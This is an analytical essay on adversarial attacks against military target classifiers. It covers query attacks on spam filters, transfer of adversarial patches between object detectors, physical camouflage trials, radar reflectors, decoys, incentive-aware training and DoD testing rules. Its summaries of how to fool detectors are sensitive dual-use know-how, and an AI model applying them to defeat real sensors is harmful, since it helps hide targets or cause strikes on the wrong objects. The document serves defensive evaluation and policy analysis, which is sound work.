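An enemy who starts out ignorant may be able to learn from the classifier's answers. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied a spammer who sends trial messages to an account behind a filter and sees which ones arrive. The spammer starts from a message that gets through and brings it closer to the intended advertisement, undoing one change at a time or replacing two changes with one, as long as the result still passes. This doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, and when every change is equally undesirable to the spammer, the method always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. On filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the spammer's word list, and more than half the attacks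 came within 17% of the optimum. (These figures exclude the 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other in which the spammer never found a first feature that mattered.) A spammer can easily send 9,000 e-mails, but a tank crew would have to drive past the sensor 9,000 times and somehow learn the classifier's decision each time. Lowd and Meek left open how much an enemy could learn by observation alone, and whether knowing the current filter would help against a retrained one.

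### Five levels of knowledge in one experiment

An enemy who can't query the classifier can build a substitute, design an attack against that, and hope the attack also works on the real one. If it does, researchers say the attack transfers. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, measured how much transfer depends on the enemy's knowledge. The team trained a small neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs until it chose the right one of ten classes 73% of the time.

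They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the direction of change in each pixel that would increase the network's error, and moves every pixel slightly in that direction. The calculation requires a network, so an enemy without access to the real one has to train its own.

| What the enemy has | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
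| The network itself | 65 | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Its training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

The architecture is the number and arrangement of the network's layers. The first row describes a white-box attack and the last describes a black-box attack.

Keeping the model secret raised accuracy under attack by ten percentage points, to 18%, but the enemy caused most of the loss in accuracy without knowing the model's details. A network with 18% accuracy is of little use, since random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider the attack enough to disrupt the fielder's operations with or without secrecy. When they blurred the black-box enemy's training images to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

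They still advise the fielder to protect its training data and the details of its model, mainly because an enemy without the data has to put effort into collecting and labeling its own. That may well delay an attack, but on these figures it wouldn't weaken the attack much.

The team also tested a way to recover from theft. The fielder splits its training data into parts, trains a separate network on each, and keeps the spare networks on a shelf. If the enemy steals the network in use, the fielder replaces it. But each network has less data to learn from. With three networks, accuracy under a black-box attack was only 10–12%, compared with 18% for one network trained on everything. Taking 11% as the middle of that range, shelving beats keeping a single network only if the probability of theft is above 70%, since

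18 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.7 = 11.

Another defence scrambled the pixels before they reached the network. It made attacks much less effective however much the enemy knew about the network, but it reduced the network's accuracy on unattacked images by 20%. It also gives the defender a new secret to keep, because an enemy who learned how the scrambling worked could copy it.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the results may vary from case to case, and there are several reasons to expect this. The enemy edited pixels directly, which no crew can do to its vehicle. In RAND's outdoor trials with printed patterns, even full knowledge of the model did not ensure success. The team also used only one simple attack method, and a better one might benefit more from stolen weights. The enemy's ignorance was mild, too. When it didn't know the architecture, it used a network of the same general type, with 32 hidden layers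 instead of 64. Finally, the small difference between 57 and 58 points could be chance.

### Attacks that transfer between detectors

More recent experiments come closer to military use because they test attacks on object detectors, which both find and classify objects in an image. Most of these experiments optimise a coloured patch against one detector and then test it on others. YOLO detectors find and classify objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies them. A third family uses transformers, networks that relate every part of an image to every other part.

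*AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches for hiding pedestrians from cameras mounted on street infrastructure. The patches' success rates varied widely depending on which detector the enemy had trained them against.

| Patch trained on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87% |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 4–30% |
| YOLO detectors | D-DETR, a transformer | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO detectors | 74–75% |

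The black-box enemy in RAND's experiment, who had the right type of network but the wrong depth, resembles the first row. An enemy who guesses the wrong family may do much worse, so hiding the family could protect a fielder more than RAND's ten points suggest. The last row limits this protection, because an enemy who doesn't know the family can train on the detector whose patches transfer best. A fielder with a YOLO detector would then gain little from secrecy.

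Other studies disagree about how much attack success drops between detector families. In *SwitchPatch* (2025), a pattern trained on YOLOv3 worked 50% of the time on YOLOv5 and 26% of the time on EfficientDet, a detector with a different design. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks on either Faster R-CNN or Mask2Former, a program that outlines objects, did not fool the other. By contrast, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that attacks transferred successfully between YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN in both directions. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), average success against seven unseen detectors ranged from 39% to 61%, depending on the detector used for training.

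The last two studies used patches designed to transfer, which may explain much of the disagreement. If so, secrecy will protect the fielder less as enemies get better at building such patches, even if they learn nothing more about the fielder's model.

Detectors within one family can also differ in robustness. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patterns on YOLO versions they were not designed for. The patterns reduced average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections, by about 0.37 on average, but by only 0.18 for the most robust version.

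An enemy with the wrong kind of model seems to achieve little. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested detectors with patches not optimised for them. Faster R-CNN's score fell only from 36.9 to 33.6. Adding image noise lowered it to 20.9, but noise can harm a detector without any patch, so one can't attribute the whole drop to transfer.

If the enemy can query a copy of the detector, perhaps from a captured drone, it doesn't need to know the detector's model family. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the detector's output scores. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantially degraded a transformer-based detector.

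Some evidence also bears on the question Lowd and Meek left open about retrained classifiers. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between building patches and hardening a detector against them, then tried the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. In some series, patches from later rounds did less damage, possibly because a hardened detector works less like an ordinary one inside. The pattern was uneven, though, and the study tested how patches carry over from hardened detectors to ordinary ones. A fielder who retrains needs to know the reverse, whether attacks built against the old version still work on the new one.

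One can't combine these figures into a single estimate, because some studies count the objects that a patch hides while others report average precision. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* also warns that precision averaged over classes does not accurately reflect how well an attack works. None of these figures comes from a fielded military classifier.

### Measuring what secrecy is worth

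Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Department of Defense repeat their study on production models. To determine how much secrecy protects a detector, testers would have to measure how often attacks succeed against the type the army fields at different levels of enemy knowledge. They should define those levels by facts they can count or check, such as whether the attacking team knows the detector's family, what share of the training images it has, how many queries it may make, and how many updates behind its copy of the detector is.

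Several teams would need to work separately at each level of information, because a skilled team with little information may beat a weak one with a lot. Each team should also be free to choose its own substitute detector, since a real enemy would pick the one on which it could develop the attacks that transfer best. Testers would need about 490 independent trials at each level of information to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 10% and 16% accuracy, at the usual 5% significance level.

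If m(k) is the miss rate against an enemy with knowledge k, the fielder could then calculate

expected miss rate = the sum over k of P(k) × m(k).

If m(k) is nearly flat, as in RAND's experiment, the fielder loses little by assuming full disclosure. If m(k) is steep, as it was for YOLO patches tested on Faster R-CNN, the result depends mostly on P(k), the probability that the enemy has each level of knowledge. The fielder can't estimate P(k) from the attack trials and would need counter-intelligence to do so. P(k) would also change whenever the enemy captured a working system.

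## What countermeasures are assumed to cost the enemy, and what the enemy is assumed to want

An enemy who has stolen the fielder's software still has to build a countermeasure, fit it to a vehicle and operate the vehicle with it attached. Game models represent this burden as a transformation cost, and the predicted error can depend heavily on that cost. In the two-model example, model B's miss rate rose from 8% to 35% when the cost of disguise fell slightly. The models described so far set this cost by assumption or by a convenient formula, not by timing a crew at work.

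### What the formulas leave out

In Brückner and Scheffer's formula, the enemy's cost is proportional to the square of the distance it moves an input. If disguising a vehicle completely costs 1 unit, disguising it halfway costs a quarter of a unit, so a budget for 25 complete disguises also covers 100 half disguises. But a real crew has to fetch the paint and mask the windows however much it paints. If that fixed work makes up a quarter of the cost of a complete disguise and the rest is proportional to the area covered, a half disguise costs 0.625 units, and the same budget covers only 40. The formula therefore favours altering every vehicle slightly, while a real army may do better to disguise a few vehicles properly and leave the rest alone.

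Dalvi and colleagues assign a separate cost to changing each feature, which suits words in an e-mail. But one tarpaulin covers a gun barrel, a turret and a unit's markings at once, so counting a separate cost for each would overstate the cost of using it.

Lost mobility is harder to quantify because the harm depends on what the vehicle is for. A net that takes ten minutes to remove hardly matters on a parked supply truck, but the crew of a rocket launcher that must leave within five minutes of firing can't use one.

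A countermeasure can also make a vehicle conspicuous to people, which works differently from a penalty subtracted from the gain. Suppose a countermeasure raises a classifier's miss rate from 10% to 40%, but also raises the chance that a human observer notices something odd from 5% to 80%. The vehicle escapes only if both overlook it. If the two are independent, its chance of escape falls from 9.5% (0.10 × 0.95) to 8% (0.40 × 0.20), so the enemy would be better off without the countermeasure even if it were free.

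The fielder can raise the enemy's costs by using several sensors. Suppose it costs the enemy 5 units to fool a camera, 10 to fool a radar and 20 to fool a radio receiver. If the fielder reports a target whenever two of the three sensors detect it, the enemy has to fool two, which costs at least 15, compared with 5 against the camera alone. If a single detection is enough, the enemy has to fool all three, which costs 35, but the fielder will get more false alarms.

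Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, since a printed pattern wouldn't fool a radar. But they warn that sensors can fail together. Their example is an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

### A Jeep in the desert

The RAND team tested what it takes to carry out an attack outdoors. They described the test in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper to their report. A Jeep drove around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet. The team put printed patches on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which were versions of Faster R-CNN trained on satellite, aircraft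 and drone images.

When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. In the desert, the patches interfered with the detectors only at low altitude. At 100 feet, a detector might report the Jeep as two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could not resolve the pattern well and the effect disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work from operational distances. Simple geometry gives a similar result. A patch one metre wide that works at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide to look the same through the same lens from 25,000 feet. (A longer lens would make a smaller patch visible again, but would also show the vehicle in more detail.) A vehicle couldn't carry a patch that large, so the method could suit only targets that rarely move.

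They also calculate that a moving vehicle would give itself away even if its patch worked 99% of the time, because a camera that takes 30 frames a second would still detect it once every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the gaps between detections could be much longer.

The trial was small, and Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that it was not comprehensive and that some evaluations were qualitative. Only one of the detectors had been trained on desert images, and the enemy had designed its patches from the training images instead of pictures of the test site. The result is therefore good evidence that a patch that works in digital tests can lose its effect outdoors, but weaker evidence of what happens when the patch and the detector have both been prepared for the same place.

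*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared a poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with strips 3.2 metres long laid around the car. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLO. In digital tests, the strips worked better, with an 85.5% drop in the detector's confidence that an object was present. In physical tests, the roof poster worked better, reducing the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The poster also travels with the car, whereas a crew would have to lay the strips again at every stop. An analyst who relied only on the digital results would therefore expect the enemy to choose the strips, even though they are less effective outdoors and harder to use.

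Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, built some of these physical limits into the design of the patch. The patch had to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle and use colours that a particular printer could produce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart. It also had to survive the loss of detail at altitude. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre patch spans only about 36 by 36 pixels, however finely the enemy prints it.

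Compared with a patch that used an evenly spaced set of digital colours, the patch limited to printable colours did better against three of six programs that outline objects and worse against two of four detectors. So a restriction that appears only to hinder an attacker may also help in some cases.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared each patch with a control of the same size. Much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the roof. No patch outperformed its control by more than 2.6 percentage points against any detector. Printed decals showed no detectable effect in the physical trial, but the trial could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% that the simulation had predicted. Twenty-one independent trials without a success would give the same limit at 95% confidence.

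### Radar reflectors and the speed of the reply

Against radar, the enemy has a cheaper option, the corner reflector. This small metal object has three faces that send a radar pulse straight back to the sensor, so it appears as a bright spot in the image. A reflector one foot wide can be bright enough to obscure nearby objects. Zhang and colleagues simulated such reflectors and added them to radar images of military vehicles. They measured a detector's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100% for how well it finds and correctly names the vehicles.

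| Condition | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The reflectors lowered the detector's performance by 25 points before retraining and by only one point afterwards. But retraining prepared the detector for a reflector at the centre of a vehicle, and the team expected that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a vehicle completely. Reflectors also draw attention, because a bright spot on a radar image usually comes from a manmade object, and the fielder may send a camera to look.

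The value of a countermeasure therefore depends on how long it lasts. If it saves the enemy g units a day and the fielder needs T days to notice and adapt, it is worth buying only when

g × T > its cost.

Suppose striping a truck costs the enemy 1 unit and saves 0.2 units a day, while a giant ground pattern costs 200 units and saves 2 a day. The stripes recover their cost after 5 days and the pattern after 100, so a fielder who adapts within two weeks will face stripes but not patterns. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a field-sized patch if the fielder can detect it within a few days. They add that the time it takes to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck, and attacks that cause misses are hard to notice by design.

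### Moves missing from the list

RAND's main conclusion is that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. One reason is that the enemy often has a cheaper and more effective option. Hartnett and colleagues argue that an attack is realistic only if the attacker has no easier or more effective method. For example, a printed pattern might hide a stop sign from a self-driving car, but so would covering the sign with a plastic sheet or knocking it down.

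The RAND team found a similar pattern with sound. A program that recognised speakers of Mandarin was right 82% of the time on average. A sophisticated attack, which added static too faint for people to notice, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the sophisticated attack, because it was designed to fool programs that transcribe speech.

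This criticism applies to the list of enemy moves as well as to their costs. In the version of the two-model example where heat shielding costs 20 points and disguise costs 30, the fielder commits to model B and expects it to miss 8% of vehicles. Suppose the crews can also throw a plain tarpaulin over each vehicle. It hides the vehicle from either model half the time and costs them 25 points, because they can't fight until they remove it. The tarpaulin gives the enemy a payoff of 25 points against either model, compared with at most 20 from anything else, so the enemy uses it and either model misses 50% of vehicles. The fielder's prediction is wrong by 42 percentage points, even though it estimated every cost on its list correctly.

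A game can also predict too many classifier errors if its list of countermeasures includes adjusting single pixels. Some useful countermeasures don't involve the vehicle at all. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that his first task in a command post at Pokrovsk, in January 2025, was to make a fake radio call, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Such a call costs almost nothing, but an image-based game can't represent it.

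A tarpaulin also fools people, so it reveals no special weakness in the classifier. That is a good reason to discount it when asking, as RAND did, whether AI adds new vulnerabilities to military systems. But a fielder who needs to know how many vehicles the classifier will miss still has to count the ones under tarpaulins.

### Whether countermeasures are getting cheaper

Research since RAND's trials suggests that camouflage against detectors is becoming easier to design. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% in physical tests, depending on the detector type. It also reports that a pattern designed for an SUV worked on a sports car and a minibus, which would let an army spread the cost of a design over a mixed fleet.

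The physical target in those tests was a 1:18 scale model. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 models, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) used printed models 18 centimetres long and only a small number of physical images. A real car needs 324 times as much film as a 1:18 model of it. Tests on models also leave out the damage from crossing muddy ground and the work of repairing the camouflage afterwards. These studies therefore provide very little evidence about the cost of using a pattern, though they provide a good deal about the cost of designing one.

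Countermeasures may also be becoming less conspicuous. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing meant to hide soldiers from drones, and criticises earlier patterns as easy for people to see. It aims to fool both detectors and human observers, and reports significantly lower detection rates for several detectors.

In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have painted military trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the AI in Ukrainian attack drones, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer interviewed by RFE/RL, thinks the paint can work because the trucks no longer resemble the classifier's training images. He expects each pattern to work only briefly. The fielder would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, and the enemy could then change the stripes. A truck with a swirling pattern has already appeared.

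Humphreys and the RAND team seem to disagree about which side can respond more easily. The RAND team says that updating a model against a known attack is often trivial, while the enemy has to rebuild something the size of a football field. Humphreys says the enemy needs only a few tins of paint. Both could be right about their own examples, but neither measures the expense or effort involved, and the reports from Ukraine do not show whether striped trucks survive more often. The crews' use of paint shows only that somebody expects it to be worth the trouble. Humphreys also says that people can easily see through the disguise, and a Ukrainian official told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike. That person can correct the classifier only if a striped truck still comes to their attention.

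Trials on full-size vehicles could settle much of this. Testers would compare a designed pattern with a plain sheet of the same size and with standard military netting, at several altitudes. They would record the cost of each, how long a crew took to fit and remove it, and how often human observers spotted it. If the designed pattern hid vehicles no better than the plain sheet, RAND's objection would stand. If it did better for the same effort, the enemy would have a reason to use it. Deciding between RAND and Humphreys would also require dated records of how long fielders took to notice a new pattern and retrain, and how long the enemy then took to replace it.

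### Five things an enemy might want

So far we have assumed that the enemy wants its vehicles to escape detection. Zhang and colleagues studied only this goal and left decoys for later work. Their finding that attacks pose little risk therefore doesn't cover an enemy who uses decoys to cause false alarms.

Suppose an area contains 50 missile launchers and 950 other objects. A classifier misses 10% of the launchers and raises false alarms on 2% of the other objects, so it produces 64 alerts a day, 45 of them real. The fielder's analysts can check 72 alerts a day, in random order. The enemy can either hang nets over 20 launchers, so that the classifier misses 60% of those, or set out 100 decoys, in which case the classifier reports 80 of them as launchers.

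| What the enemy wants | What it does | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Launchers not found that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No action) | Nothing | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Misses | Covers 20 launchers | 30% | 2% | 30% |
| False alarms or delay | Sets out 100 decoys | 10% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Loss of trust | Sets out 100 decoys until the analysts ignore the classifier | 10% | 9.4% | 100% |
| A strike on the wrong object | Makes one bus look like a launcher | 10% | 2.1% | 10% |

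The decoys don't change the classifier's miss rate, but they raise its output to 144 alerts a day. The analysts reach only half of these, so they find 22 or 23 launchers instead of 45. The share of alerts that are real falls from 70% to 31%. If the analysts stop using the classifier and have no other way of searching, they find nothing. Zhang and colleagues also mention this danger, but add that decoys give the fielder fresh examples for retraining.

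The last row is the hardest to capture if we express reliability as an error rate. One extra false alarm among 950 objects raises the rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, but it could lead to an attack on a bus full of civilians.

Real armies pursue several of these goals. *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (Defense Express, December 2026) reports that Russian forces were placing dummy launchers in plain view near well-hidden real ones. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in trenches, which could make an attacker waste ammunition. The US-made Hornet drones that Ukraine uses reportedly cost $6,000 each, so a dummy that attracts one is financially worthwhile if it costs less.

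Testers could sort these goals by whether they threaten a system's availability, integrity or confidentiality, a scheme from computer security. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends attacking all three when testing an AI component. Misses and false alarms damage the component's integrity. An enemy who floods the analysts with alerts, or persuades them to ignore the system, reduces its availability.

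The fielder's best classifier also depends on the enemy's goal. In the paint example, targets scored 2 on average and non-targets −2, and the enemy could lower target scores by 1. Suppose the enemy can also disguise non-targets as targets, raising their scores by 1. The table gives the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

| Threshold | Enemy hides targets | Enemy dresses up non-targets | Enemy does both |
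|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.7% | 15.7% | 18.8% |
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |

Setting the threshold at −0.5 instead of 0 saves the fielder 2.4 points if the enemy wants misses, but adds 6.6 points if the enemy wants false alarms. The fielder should therefore keep the threshold at 0, where it would be set without considering the enemy, unless it is about 73% sure of the enemy's goal.

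### Training against an enemy with a stated goal

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, study the same choice for neural networks with many classes. Ordinary adversarial training prepares for an enemy who gains from any mistake. They argue that most real opponents gain only from some mistakes. An army gains if the classifier mistakes its launcher for a lorry, but if the classifier mistakes it for a tank, the fielder will probably fire anyway.

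They describe the enemy's goal with a table u(y, y′), which is 1 if the enemy gains when the classifier labels an object of class y as y′, and 0 if it doesn't. For each image, the enemy looks for a small alteration that produces a label with u = 1. The fielder writes down a set U of goals that it considers possible, and trains the network f to achieve

min over f of [ max over u in U of the average error of f on images altered to suit u ].

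If U contains every possible goal, this is ordinary adversarial training. If U contains only an enemy who gains nothing from any mistake, it is ordinary training without attacks. Between these extremes, the fielder defends against fewer wrong labels than in adversarial training. Ehrenberg and colleagues find that adversarial training also defends against labels that an enemy with limited goals doesn't want, which leaves the network more exposed to the labels that enemy does want.

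One experiment used the CIFAR-10 photographs, which show four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. One enemy wanted errors between the two groups, such as a dog labelled as a truck, and another wanted errors within a group, such as a dog labelled as a cat. All enemies could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The table gives the accuracy of VGG networks after different kinds of training.

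| Trained against | No attack | Enemy wants errors between groups | Enemy wants errors within groups | Enemy wants any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors between groups | 80.3% | 69.8% | 23.8% | 25.0% |
| Errors within groups | 72.2% | 48.5% | 50.9% | 33.7% |
| Any error | 67.7% | 56.8% | 46.4% | 39.3% |

The most accurate network against each enemy was the one trained for that enemy. The network trained against errors between groups was 13 points more accurate than the one trained against any error when the enemy wanted errors between groups, and 12.6 points more accurate when nobody attacked. The network trained against errors within groups had a 4.5-point advantage when the enemy wanted those errors. Ehrenberg and colleagues explain that errors between groups are harder to cause, so a network that has to prevent only those has an easier task.

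A wrong guess was expensive. The network prepared for errors between groups fell to 23.8% when the enemy wanted errors within groups, compared with 46.4% for ordinary adversarial training. (Even these figures may be too high. An enemy who accepts any error should do at least as much damage as one who accepts only some, yet accuracy against it was 25.0%, so the simulated attacks weren't always the most damaging ones available.)

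If one of these two enemies attacks every image, the specialised network gains 13 points of accuracy when the fielder guesses the enemy's goal correctly and loses 22.6 when the guess is wrong. It therefore has the higher expected accuracy only if the fielder is more than about 63% sure of the goal. If the enemy attacks only half the images, this threshold falls to about 28%, because the specialised network does better on ordinary images.

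The gains varied in other experiments. On road signs, a specialised network of another type, ResNet18, was right 64.9% of the time against an enemy seeking errors within groups, compared with 55.4% after adversarial training. But the two had used different batch sizes (the number of images processed at each training step), because each method worked best with a different one. When both used the same batch size, the specialised network's accuracy fell to 57.0% and most of its advantage disappeared. On a collection with 100 classes in 20 groups, knowing that the enemy wanted errors between groups gave VGG no advantage. That knowledge ruled out only about 5% of the possible errors.

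Ehrenberg and colleagues also hedged by training partly against the expected enemy and partly against others chosen at random. This reduced the damage from a wrong guess about the enemy, but against the worst possible enemy it never matched ordinary adversarial training. None of the experiments involved physical objects or military images.

### When the enemy hides its goal

Defenders of worst-case training can reply that an enemy at war conceals its goals and may change them by next month. Ehrenberg and colleagues partly concede this, writing that adversarial training is "safer" for alterations of a given size because it protects against every goal. They answer that this safety always has drawbacks, including lower accuracy when nobody attacks, and that a fielder with good information about the enemy need not accept them in full.

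The launcher example gives the worst-case side a stronger argument. An enemy may have one steady aim, such as keeping its launchers safe, and still change which mistakes it tries to cause. With 72 checks a day, decoys leave 55% of launchers unfound and nets leave only 30%, so the enemy should use decoys to cause false alarms. Above 112 checks a day, it should switch to nets, and if the fielder hires enough analysts to check all 144 alerts, decoys achieve nothing. A fielder who correctly identified the enemy's aim could therefore still prepare for the wrong mistakes, and could change which mistakes the enemy prefers to cause by changing how many analysts it employs.

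Ehrenberg's method can allow for this by including both kinds of mistake in U, or the fielder can assign probabilities to goals as it did to costs. The more goals the method includes, the closer it comes to ordinary adversarial training, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much a fielder can safely leave out.

Records of past countermeasures would help to settle this. Analysts could sort the countermeasures by the mistake each was likely to cause, then check whether the pattern before a change of classifier or staffing predicted the pattern afterwards. They would have to include attempts that the fielder discovered only later, since successful concealment is the least likely to appear in the records. They could also run exercises that give teams an aim, such as protecting launchers, and let them choose which mistakes to cause. The VGG results would favour training against a stated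 goal if forecasts of the enemy's choice were right nine times out of ten, but would favour preparing for any error if forecasts were right only half the time and every image came under attack.

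## Whether a test programme can estimate the equilibrium error rate

Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required tests of certain weapons to take account of an enemy who adapts to them. The first version of its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen. It required testing and training to ensure that these weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries".

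The version that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "sufficient confidence" instead of a promise to ensure, and describes adaptive adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Both changes bring the rule closer to a game model, because the first allows for a test producing an estimate and the second limits the moves the enemy can make.

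The directive's glossary doesn't define "realistic" or "practicable". If the words cover anything a crew could physically do, the tester needs a list of possible moves and gets a worst-case error rate. If they cover only what a sensible enemy would bother to do, the tester also needs to know the penalty the enemy incurs for each move. In the two-model example, with penalties of 20 points for heat shielding and 30 for disguise, model B's miss rate is 35% on the first reading and 8% on the second.

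The directive also gives no figure for sufficient confidence. It assigns the Pentagon's head of research to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, senior officials must check that the planned tests are strict enough given the harm an "unintended engagement" could do.

An unintended engagement is an attack on something commanders did not mean to hit. With a target classifier, it would usually start with a false alarm. A tester who solved a game for the miss rate alone would therefore leave out the error the directive mainly aims to prevent.

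The directive's definition of "failure" includes loss of function caused by decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures, along with software faults and human error. A programme manager therefore can't exclude an error from the count on the grounds that the enemy caused it. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so it applies to a classifier that finds targets for an armed drone but not to the same classifier on an unarmed surveillance drone.

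### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update. The official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June. Section 3(a) gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days (until 3 September) to issue the update and requires a yearly review after that. The order mentions the chain of command and the pace of AI development but gives no instruction about countermeasures.

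The 2023 text still appears to be in force. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) described it as the current requirement on 16 September, almost two weeks after the deadline. A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that congressional staff were still negotiating a final bill in mid-November.

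The memorandum defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This works well for an engine, since a tester can specify the temperature and the load. For a classifier facing an enemy, the conditions would have to include what the enemy can do, what it knows and what it must give up to use each countermeasure. The White House separately defines robustness as keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including ones the designers didn't intend. Neither definition distinguishes circumstances that arise by chance from those the enemy picks.

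A more specific answer may come from section 5(f), which gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. White House officials review the methods before publication, and some may be classified.

The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook and DOT&E's criteria for adequate tests already direct testers' attention to attacks. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned members of Congress about the effect of small input changes. A tester who follows this advice will try some countermeasures, but will still need a way to estimate from the results the error rate that the fielder should expect.

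### What an attack and a proof can each bound

For a fixed classifier h and a list of permitted enemy moves, let W(h) be the worst-case miss rate. Let E(h) be the miss rate after an enemy who knows the classifier makes its best reply, taking its costs into account.

A red team is a group that attacks its own side's system in order to find weaknesses. If it finds a countermeasure that causes a miss rate a, the worst case is at least that bad. A mathematical certificate works from the other side. It is a proof that no move of a certain kind can push the miss rate above some figure c. Together they give

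a ≤ W(h) ≤ c.

The enemy's best reply is one of the permitted moves, so the equilibrium error rate E(h) can't exceed W(h) or c. But E(h) can be far below a. For example, a red team that disguised vehicles against model B would report an error rate of 35% instead of 8%.

The red team can say something about E(h) if it also estimates what its attack would cost the enemy. Suppose the cost is equal to k percentage points of misses. An enemy who replies as well as possible must end up with a payoff of at least a − k, because it could always have used this attack. Its payoff is the miss rate minus the cost of whatever it does, and that cost is never negative. So

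E(h) ≥ a − k.

For shape disguise against model B, this gives only 35 − 30, or 5%. For the plain tarpaulin from the earlier example, which hid half the vehicles at a cost of 25 points, it gives 25% for either model. An attack that hid every vehicle but cost 95 points would give 5% again. Red teams tend to get credit for attacks that always work, but a cheap attack that works half the time can reveal more about the miss rate to expect. (The inequality assumes that the enemy wants misses, knows the classifier and has thought of the attack.)

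The guaranteed miss rate of 6.7% in the paint example is a simple certificate because it follows from the limit on the paint, so nobody has to test any patterns to establish it.

Large neural networks have no such simple score, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found a method that works for them, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The tester adds random noise to many copies of an image and lets the network vote on them. If one class wins with a probability of at least p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no alteration shorter than

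R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, and the length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. The reasoning is that a short alteration only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the votes can't change.

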